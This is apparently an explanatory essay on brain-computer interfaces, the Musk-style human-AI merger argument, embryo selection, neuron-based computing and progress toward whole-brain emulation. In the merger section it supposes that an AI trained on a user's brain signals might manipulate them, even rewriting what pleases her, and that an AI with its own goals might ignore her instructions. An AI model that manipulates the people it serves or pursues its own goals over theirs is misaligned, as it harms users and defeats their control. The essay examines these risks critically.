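- In China about 120 people have lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. Surgeons have implanted one device, Beinao-1, more than 40 times, as People's Daily Online's *「北脳1号」、人体への埋め込み手術40例以上を実施 麻痺患者の運動機能再建を支援* (2026) reports. Another, NEO, won approval for sale in March, and China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) describes its first commercial implant in July.
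- Merge Labs, a start-up that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is at the research stage. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, and expects the move from research to products to take decades, according to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*.

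In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) cautions against simply adding these counts together, because the groups studied are small and sometimes overlap.

Researchers usually give the speed of an interface in bits per second. In a common test the user selects one highlighted square after another on a grid of *N* squares. If the user makes *c* correct and *w* wrong selections in *t* seconds, the rate is

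bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*c* − *w*) / *t*

Some Neuralink users have passed 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Selecting one correct square a second on a 900-square grid, with no mistakes, gives about 9.8 bits per second. In 2017, three people using earlier research devices reached between 1.4 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The best rates have risen perhaps threefold in nine years, while Musk has predicted a rise of several orders of magnitude.

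Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed 110 characters a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Because English is so predictable, that is only roughly 2 bits of information per second. It would be nearly 9 if every character were equally likely.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* advertises more than 200 bits per second for its brain implant. The company measured this before its first long-term human implant, so the figure shows how much data the hardware can carry, not how much a person can deliberately express through it, which may be much less. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected estimates from typing, speech, video games and memory contests and found that people's deliberate output clusters around 10 bits per second, whatever the task.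 If the brain sets that limit rather than the fingers, better electrodes will help paralysed people a great deal but do little for everyone else.

### Musk's argument for merging

Musk set out his case in interviews for Tim Urban's essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). He argued that people with phones are already cyborgs of a kind, but that they output information very slowly, mostly through their thumbs, and that machines that think far faster will leave them behind. With a fast enough link between brain and computer, he said, AI could instead become another layer of the person, serving that person's will. If millions of people had such a layer, no single machine or company would hold all the power.

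Joining or enhancing humans would produce powerful agents with human motives only if the human part is in charge. In some existing systems it clearly is. Xinhua's *Brain to regain* (2026) describes a paralysed man who walks by imagining the movements. He decides to walk, and his implants read his brain activity and stimulate his spinal cord.

According to Huxiu, Synchron's chat feature lets the user indicate roughly what they mean and then pick one of several replies drafted by an OpenAI model. Picking one of four drafts takes 2 bits, while a reply of a hundred letters contains about 100 bits, at one bit per letter, so the model has supplied nearly all of the message. The user is still in control if one of the drafts is what they wanted to say, but a tired person may send the nearest one when none is quite right.

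Suppose that Ruth merges with an AI agent that manages her money, correspondence and work, through a channel that carries 40 bits per second, about four times the rate of a computer mouse. The agent makes 1,000 decisions a second, each between four equally likely options, so fully specifying its behaviour would take 2,000 bits per second. Ruth can supply at most 2% of those bits, enough to dictate 20 of every 1,000 decisions. The other 980 must depend on something else, mainly the agent's training and the information it is reading. Raising her channel to 200 bits per second would raise her share to 10%, but if the agent then became ten times faster, her share would fall to 1%. Delay reduces her control further. Even at the agent's original speed, if Ruth needs half a second to notice a mistake and object, it will have made 500 more decisions by then.

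Ruth may still control much more than 2% of what matters. A passenger who tells a taxi driver "the children's hospital, quickly" determines where the car goes with very few bits, although the driver makes thousands of small decisions on the way. But this works because the driver understands what the passenger wants and is willing to do it. An AI like that would be safe to instruct by keyboard. If the AI has goals of its own, the faster channel lets Ruth send it more instructions but gives it no reason to follow them. So merging seems to require an AI that is already willing to do what Ruth wants, which is what merging was supposed to provide.

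The argument is stronger if the implant carries feedback to the AI as well as commands. In 2017 researchers from Boston University and MIT had people wear an electrode cap while watching a robot sort objects. The cap detected the signal the brain produces when a person notices a mistake, and the robot could use that signal to correct itself. Frequent, detailed reactions of this kind might teach an AI what Ruth cares about faster than anything she would think to type. This would be useful, but it would cover only the mistakes she noticed, and she would notice few of those 1,000 decisions a second.

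Musk gave another reply on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019. He said the cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, a loose name for older brain structures involved in emotion and drive, yet it spends most of its effort trying to satisfy that system. If the simpler part can direct the cleverer one, perhaps a person could direct an AI in the same way.

This is crude neuroscience, but it is a fair objection to the view that the smarter component must always take over. It leaves out how the brain came to be arranged like this. Evolution shaped the cortex and those older structures together, and the cortex learns from their reward signals throughout life. A company trains a commercial AI without any input from Ruth's limbic system. To copy the brain's arrangement, engineers would have to train the AI on signals from her brain, which would give it an incentive to produce those signals in whatever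 way was easiest. If the device could also write to her brain, the easiest way might be to change what pleases her. The Johnny Cash case suggests that this is possible at least on a small scale.

Stuart Russell, who came up with the coffee robot example, objects to the premise. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake somewhere. He would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and defer to them. His objection doesn't show that merging would fail, and someone who expects dangerous AI anyway could agree with him and still want the surgery. But the surgery would have to work, and for the reasons above, connecting a brain to a dangerous AI does not by itself make the AI safe.

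### Could the machine be part of the person?

Ruth and the AI may not be two separate things, although asking which of them is steering assumes that they are. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that something outside the head is part of the mind if it does a job we would readily call mental if it were done inside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address is among his beliefs even before he looks it up. By the same reasoning, an AI that Ruth always carries and relies on might be part of her, and its decisions would then be hers.

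But Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind: he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. More tentatively, they suggest a fourth condition, that the information is there because he consciously endorsed it at some point. An AI could meet the first three conditions but would mostly fail the fourth, since Ruth has never considered the great majority of what it decides.

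The notebook also has no aims, and an agent does. Clark and Chalmers come closer to that case when they suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs, and perhaps even desires. Suppose they are right. The waiter would then hold Ruth's desire for the fish, and also his own desire to sell her the expensive wine. Calling him part of her extended mind does not make the second desire hers. The extended-mind argument can tell us that some of a person's motives may lie outside the skull, but we would still have to find out which of the machine's aims came from her. (Replacing the brain itself piece by piece raises a different puzzle, closer to uploading.)

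### Making the brain itself smarter

Biological enhancement avoids the steering problem because there is no second agent. But it is slow, and the gains may be small compared with what machines can do.

In embryo selection, a couple using IVF produces several embryos. A laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each, adds up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants to predict some trait, and the couple implants the embryo with the best score. If *s* is the spread of predicted scores among the embryos, the expected gain over choosing at random is

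gain = *i*(*n*) × *s*

where *i*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assumed that a good future predictor would give a spread of 7.5 IQ points. That makes the gain about 4 points for the best of two, 11.5 for the best of ten and 19 for the best of a hundred. The returns diminish quickly, and predictors have been much weaker than this. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that a typical couple using the scores then available would gain about 2.5 points.

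Larger gains would need repeated selection. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them and select again, compressing many human generations into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds would add up to 130 IQ points. It is unclear what a gain that large would mean, because nobody has ever tested a person in that range. Biologists have made working eggs from mouse stem cells, but the technique remains experimental in humans.

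Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly instead of selecting among embryos that vary by chance. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited a single gene in human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and he went to prison for it. Intelligence is much harder to edit because thousands of variants affect it, each by a tiny amount, and studies often identify a stretch of DNA without showing which letter in it makes the difference. Every edit also carries some risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each correct edit added 0.2 IQ points and had a one in a thousand chance of doing serious harm, a hundred edits would add 20 points and seriously harm about one child in ten.

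The children would then have to grow up, and someone conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052. Enhancing adults would avoid this delay, but the edits would have to reach a large share of the cells in an already developed brain, and nobody knows how much difference they would make there.

This route does well at producing human motives. An enhanced Ruth would have grown up with parents, friends and a body, and there is no obvious reason she would love her son less. Her temperament might differ a little, since genetic variants that affect cognition are also weakly linked to personality and mental illness. She would probably still fall within the ordinary human range, though that range includes some very unpleasant people.

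Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the general strategy "augmentation", which means making a mind with acceptable motives more intelligent, instead of building an intelligent system and then trying to give it good motives. The same idea applies to enhancing an emulation. Nobody has to write human values down, but the resulting motives can be no better than the original ones, and large changes in ability might disturb motives that were stable before. The risk of disturbance seems mild for biological humans, because the changes are small and each generation takes decades, which leaves plenty of time to see how people turn out. A brain joined to a powerful AI would not have that safeguard.

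### Would enhanced humans make AI safer?

Enhanced people might help with the problem of controlling machines even if they never rival them. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, and they regard human enhancement as one of the more promising things to pursue during it. They think current researchers on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want, too easily persuade themselves that a scheme will work. The task, they argue, needs people able enough to recognise when they don't have a solution. Enhanced humans would also start out caring about other people as humans ordinarily do, which no one has shown how to ensure in a machine.

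Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that this would change much. He expects enhanced humans to do better alignment research and better capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and so to leave the world in a similar position. A simple model shows why. Suppose that solving alignment takes *A* units of work at a rate of *a* per year, and that building dangerous AI takes *C* units at a rate of *c*. Alignment comes first if

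*A*/*a* < *C*/*c*

If enhanced researchers multiply both rates by the same factor, the order stays the same and both problems arrive sooner. Byrnes adds that enhanced people would still be short of time for work that takes years however clever the staff are, so alignment research done now would help them too.

The factor cancels only if enhancement helps both kinds of work equally. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a halt would hold *c* down, and that wiser researchers would choose not to work on capabilities. This answer depends mostly on the halt, and there is good reason to doubt that, without one, intelligence alone would change what people choose.

 

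Very able people already work on AI capabilities because of curiosity, money, prestige or the belief that a rival would do it worse, and enhanced people would have the same motives.

### Living neurons as computers

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grows neurons on chips. Some of the cells are human, so its work can look like a quick way to make a machine with human motives. In its best-known experiment, which Brett Kagan and colleagues published in 2022, about 800,000 human or mouse neurons grew over a grid of electrodes and played a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Others recorded the neurons' activity, and software moved the paddle up or down according to which of two regions was more active.

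The researchers gave the cells feedback by varying how predictable the stimulation was, since they could not reward them with food or praise. The culture received a brief, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Rallies grew longer within about five minutes, and cultures that received no such feedback did not improve in the same way. Kagan and colleagues explained this with the free-energy principle, a theory that neural systems act to make their inputs more predictable.

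Random stimulation may also have simply disrupted whatever activity led to a miss and left the rest in place. If someone shakes a tray of marbles whenever their pattern is bad and leaves it alone whenever the pattern is good, the marbles will tend to end up in a good pattern without wanting anything. Neurons adapt in ways that marbles can't, so the comparison probably understates what they do, but it shows that improvement at a task does not require a desire to succeed. The paper's title attributed sentience to the cultures, and another group of researchers published an objection to the word.

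Kagan's team chose the goal of hitting the ball, and could in principle have trained the cells to avoid it by reversing the feedback. The culture had no body to keep alive, no hormones, no childhood and nobody to love or compete with. It also lacked the organised structures that produce hunger and fear in a whole brain. Human cells did somewhat better than mouse cells, but both learned, so whatever drove the improvement was not unique to humans. A human neuron carries a human genome, but Ruth's love for her son depends on how billions of her neurons are connected, and a dish of neurons grown from her skin cells would have none of those connections.

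## How far has whole-brain emulation got?

Nobody has emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons lists the minimum a viable emulation would need: a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, chemical signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity (the changes in neurons and their connections by which a brain learns). No existing model has all of these. The closest so far is a model of the fruit fly's brain that correctly predicts parts of how flies feed and groom.

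### From a living brain to a running model

Work on an emulation begins while the animal is alive, because a preserved brain shows how neurons connect but not how they behave. Biologists often engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cells are active, and film them through a microscope. Filming can follow a great many neurons at once, but it is usually too slow to detect single spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons communicate. Electrodes can detect spikes, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off to see what effects those neurons have. Modellers use some of these recordings to help set the model's parameters, and hold back others to test whether the finished model predicts the activity in them.

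Technicians then kill the animal, fix its brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope photographs the slices, and software traces each neuron from one image to the next. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. This proofreading has been the most laborious stage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on small animals costs roughly $100 per neuron. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require lowering that to about one cent.

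The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers then decide how each neuron should respond to input and how strong each connection should be, and run the resulting equations on a computer. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body. In a complete loop, events in the world stimulate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, its output neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the senses receive.

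### What a wiring map leaves out

Most models built from a connectome use a drastic simplification, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains for a general audience. It treats a neuron as a single point with a voltage *V* that rises with input and leaks back towards its resting value:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the neuron's electrical resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. Suppose the threshold is 10 millivolts above rest, τ is 20 milliseconds, and the voltage resets to rest. A steady input that could raise the voltage by only 9 millivolts will never make the neuron fire, but one that could raise it by 20 millivolts makes it fire about every 14 milliseconds (τ ln 2).

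The connectome determines which neurons supply the current:

I_i(t) = w Σ_j A_ij s_j(t)

*A_ij* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits its targets. The term *s_j(t)* is the pulse that arrives after neuron *j* spikes, and *w* is the strength of one synapse.

Real synapses differ in strength and delay rather than sharing a single *w*, and neurons differ in their thresholds and electrical properties. A table of synapse counts doesn't include any of this. Electron microscopy also shows little about which receptors a synapse has, and it often misses gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons.

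Some signals don't use the mapped connections. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the routes the anatomy suggested, partly because neurons release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. How much these omissions matter probably depends on the behaviour, and the only way to find out is to build models and compare them with animals.

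### Worms and fish

The table gives the state of the data for the five animals that researchers study most for this purpose.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best recording of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half of them, for minutes |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Over 70,000, about once a second |
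| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Part of the brain, several times a second |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 of 500 cubic millimetres | About a million, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 of 1.2 million cubic millimetres | About 100, for 10–20 minutes |

Sceptics ask why there is still no working emulation of a worm, forty years after the first worm connectome. Schons answers that the worm is surprisingly hard to track and model. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Many of its neurons also signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so the standard equation suits them badly.

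OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that could crawl, but its nervous system received no sensory signals back from its body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added that feedback. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, drives 96 simulated muscles and zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as worms do. Its builders had no measurements of how strong most of the connections were, so they used a computer to search for strengths that reproduced the patterns in recorded activity. Other sets of strengths might have reproduced those patterns equally well, so the model could move like a worm through different mechanisms from a real worm's, which emulation is supposed to rule out.

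The larval zebrafish is transparent, so almost its entire brain is visible under a microscope. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google filmed one larva's neurons for two hours while it reacted to flashes and moving patterns, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Modellers most need activity and wiring data from the same individual, and such data are rare. Schons expected the wiring map to be finished during 2026.

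Until then, models of the fish each cover only part of it. One used the wiring of about 3,000 brainstem neurons to correctly predict how different groups of them respond to eye position. Another, with a simplified visual circuit, steered a robot to hold its place in moving water using only vision. A third predicts the film of brain activity without using any wiring. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, it is a simulation rather than an emulation. Training it on two other fish first did not improve its predictions.

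### The fruit fly

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same integrate-and-fire properties and used its predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The only number they had to fit was the strength of a single synapse, which they adjusted until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, at about 80% of its maximum rate. Neurons in the model stayed silent unless stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active.

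The team then compared the model with real flies. They stimulated taste neurons and touch sensors in the model and checked the activity against recordings. They also deleted neurons from the model and compared the effect with that in flies with the same cells genetically silenced. Finally, they predicted which neurons would trigger feeding or grooming when activated with light. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose team includes Shiu, report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. That is high accuracy for a model with one fitted number, and it is good evidence that synapse counts carry much of the information needed to explain feeding and grooming.

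The same percentage reached a far larger audience in March 2026. Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) wrote that the fly "has 91% behavior accuracy". But that figure is based on the 164 predictions from Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, and they concerned particular neurons in feeding and grooming. It does not measure how much of a fly's behavior the virtual fly reproduces, or how often its movements match a real fly's. Nobody has reported a comparable score for the virtual fly as a whole.

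Two days later, Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system connects Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch sensors on the antennae.

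To move the body, the team reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain towards its body. Two control turning, one controls forward speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. Separate controllers, which the team had trained to imitate walking flies, turn these commands into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without modelling the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Eon describes the visual input as "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

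The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network, connected to the body in this way, might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the simulated fly was not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. A simple test of Turaga's objection would be to scramble the brain's wiring, keep everything else the same, and see whether the fly still reaches its food. The objection is strongest for walking, since the trained controllers supply the movements. It is weaker for feeding and grooming, because Shiu's group had already compared the relevant neurons with those of living flies.

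The virtual fly is also a poor model of wanting food. A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has eaten recently, but Eon's model has almost nothing that corresponds to hunger. It also cannot learn, so it is a frozen emulation at best.

Eon had difficulty partly because its connectome covered only the brain. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a fly's entire nervous system, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes evidence from it that local circuits help control behaviour. If so, reading out a few commands from the brain misses some of the circuitry that controls what a fly does.

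A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners, followed in September. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented it to the public. The map contains about 166,000 neurons, including about 33,000 in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Modellers could now try to use the fly's own motor circuits to move a virtual body.

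Within days, social media was full of fly brains apparently playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game of slashing blocks in time to music. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it had trained too heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

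Other programmers had attached a flexible, trainable network to the connectome's outputs. Such a network can learn the game on its own from whatever activity reaches it, so a high score is little evidence about the fly. Others had trained the connectome itself, adjusting its connection strengths until it played well. This produces an ordinary artificial neural network that is wired like a fly's brain but whose connection strengths no longer come from the fly. Mineault enjoyed the stunts and thinks some real science may come of them, but he regards a working loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved problem.

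### Mice and people

No complete mouse connectome exists. The largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 proofreaders had corrected about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, and the goal of an American programme is to have the infrastructure for a full map in place by 2033.

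A mouse brain is also too big to film in full, because light scatters in tissue and microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. No foreseeable technology will record all 70 million neurons at once. A mouse emulation will therefore depend on predicting neurons' behaviour from their structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

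Models of small pieces of the brain give some grounds for hope. The Allen Institute simulated a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, tuning the connections until its firing resembled recorded activity. The model implied wiring patterns that nobody had yet measured, and independent experiments later confirmed some of them.

For humans, the largest detailed sample is a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included only 104 that people had fully proofread.

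Simulations have nevertheless reached the size of a human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The model was not a copy of that brain, because the scan was far too coarse to show individual neurons and each simulated neuron had only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

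### How long a human scan would take

Tracing neurons requires images in which each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, is about 10 nanometres across. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ such voxels, and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. A fast electron microscope that captures 200 million voxels a second would need

5 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years.

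Twenty microscopes could therefore do the job in four years, for a total of 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years, or 19,000 microscopes running for a decade.

This may be optimistic. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that projected a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest 40 to 50 microscopes for five years. Scaling those projections up to a human brain gives 240,000 to 600,000 microscope-years.

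Proofreading would be a bigger obstacle at present rates. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample, so 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years. Even with Google's tracing software PATHFINDER, which Schons credits with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold, the task would take nearly two million working years. A human connectome is feasible only if software does practically all of the proofreading, which many experts expect it to do before long.

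Expansion microscopy could make the imaging much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. The tissue swells evenly, making details that were once too small visible under an ordinary light microscope. Fluorescent labels can also mark particular receptors and other proteins, providing some of the information that electron microscopy misses.

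The best demonstration so far enlarged mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, which is slower than electron microscopy. Any time saved would have to come from faster optics. A system called ExA-SPIM already captures 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many as the microscope in that demonstration. If it could work at the same resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion.

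Nobody has combined the two methods, and ExA-SPIM's images are currently about twelve times too coarse. Handling the tissue would also be a large job. A 1.2-litre brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would fill nearly 5,000 litres, so technicians would have to process it in many small blocks and software would have to fit the images back together.

### What it would cost to run

The number of chips an emulation needs depends mainly on memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Storing 16 bytes for each would take 2.7 petabytes, the memory of about 34,000 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Tracking the slow changes involved in learning might double the data per synapse, while storing numbers less precisely and leaving out the weakest synapses would reduce the total. A plausible range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips for each emulation. Schons's figure of 20,000, for the simplest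 kind of neuron model, falls in the middle.

This range depends on some optimistic assumptions. Each simulated neuron has only five electrical compartments, and the software updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of 10,000 times a second. Nobody has shown that a brain model behaves normally without its weakest synapses. If individual molecules matter, an emulation could need vastly more hardware. But some newer chips have more than three times as much memory as an H100, so an emulation would need fewer of them.

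More chips would not make the emulation think much faster. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step. To run at ten times human speed, they would have to finish each step in 10 microseconds, but with 20,000 chips, calculating the neurons' voltages alone takes about 11. A realistic speed is therefore between one and five times that of a person. At $2 per chip-hour, the emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour to run.

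### When might it happen?

The median estimate of 2064 comes from a model by one researcher and not from a survey of experts. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios, in each of which emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Sandberg's model assumes that serious work on scanning begins at a random point within 30 years and takes about ten years, give or take ten. Work on the neuroscience starts at the same time, but how long it takes varies much more. The hardware is ready once a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion can buy enough computing power. Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, it did so by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%. In a fifth of all scenarios, the hardware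 never became good enough. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely guesses. Using a different set of historical computing prices moved the median to 2059.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, but that part of the model now looks dated. Renting 20,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour costs about $350 million, which is within the assumed budget. If five-compartment neurons are detailed enough, the remaining obstacles are scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg pointed out that a neuroscience breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent stagnation, and that computing might by then be cheap enough to run many emulations at once.

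Schons is more optimistic but hardly more certain. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons allows for errors of ten years on the mouse and 20 to 50 on the human, so a human emulation could come as late as the end of the century. The forecast is for a generic human brain, which modellers would assemble from many people's data. An emulation of Ruth that remembered her son would be harder, and Schons gives no date for one.

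AI has already brought whole-brain emulation closer by taking over much of the tracing. In the Wellcome report's budget for a mouse connectome, imaging cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading cost $7 billion to $21 billion, so automating the proofreading would cut the total by more than 95%. AI might also learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which would help with the hardest scientific problem. Schons doubts that AI will bring similar gains across the whole process, because so much of it consists of handling tissue, where the speed of chemical reactions is the limit.

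Money can speed up some of the physical work, since twice as many microscopes can finish a scan in half the time. Other steps have to happen in order. Neurons grown in a dish for experiments take one to three months to mature, and fixing, swelling and staining a brain takes weeks. A sensible team would scan and emulate several mice before trying a person, because a scan destroys the brain and the team can't go back for a measurement it forgot. Even if AI took over all the design and analysis tomorrow, the first human emulation would probably be at least a year away.

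## What must be copied for a person's drives and values to survive?

If technicians scanned Ruth's brain well enough to run it, the emulation might talk like her, recognise her son's photograph and remember his birthday, but not care much about him. Motives seem to depend heavily on small structures deep in the brain, on chemicals that reach neurons without following the wiring, on signals from the body, and on the rules by which connections change. Researchers know much less about most of these than about how neurons fire, and a mistake in copying any of them might take months to show.

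### Where motives come from

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that enhanced humans would make AI much safer, has developed an account of motivation that many people in AI safety use. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. It produces almost nothing useful early in life and improves with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genes lay down in advance. It gives a cold person goosebumps and sends rewards to the learning part. On this view, humans learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering parts reward different things.

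Byrnes calls these built-in sources of reward innate drives. An explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, comes from innate drives combined with what a person has learned. A standard formula for learning from reward shows how the work divides:

V ← V + α(r − V)

*V* is the value the brain currently places on some action, *r* is the reward that follows it, and α is a small number that sets how fast the brain learns. The learning part stores *V*, and the steering part supplies *r*. Real brains are far more complicated, but the formula is enough to show how a motive could fade.

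Ruth loves her son, even though her genes built her steering part long before he existed. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes Byrnes's explanation of how this is possible in Asterisk. The learning part contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors, and each learns to forecast one reaction of the steering part. When Ruth's son was a baby, his crying and his touch would have set off innate reactions in her, and the predictors would have learned which of her thoughts came just before them. Eventually, just thinking of him would have triggered those reactions. Her love would then depend on her idea of her son, on the learned links between that idea and the predictors, and on the innate circuits whose reactions they forecast. An emulation that lacked any of these could lose the love.

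This is one researcher's synthesis. Marblestone finds it persuasive but calls it "far from validated in its details". Some evidence fits it well. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if evolution put its most specialised circuits there. In *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified one group of hypothalamic neurons that makes isolated mice seek company and another that makes them stop once they have had enough.

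However, *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* reports that even brief isolation changes the synapses on certain dopamine neurons in the mouse brainstem. The steering part therefore holds some of an individual's history, so builders could not safely give everyone a standard one.

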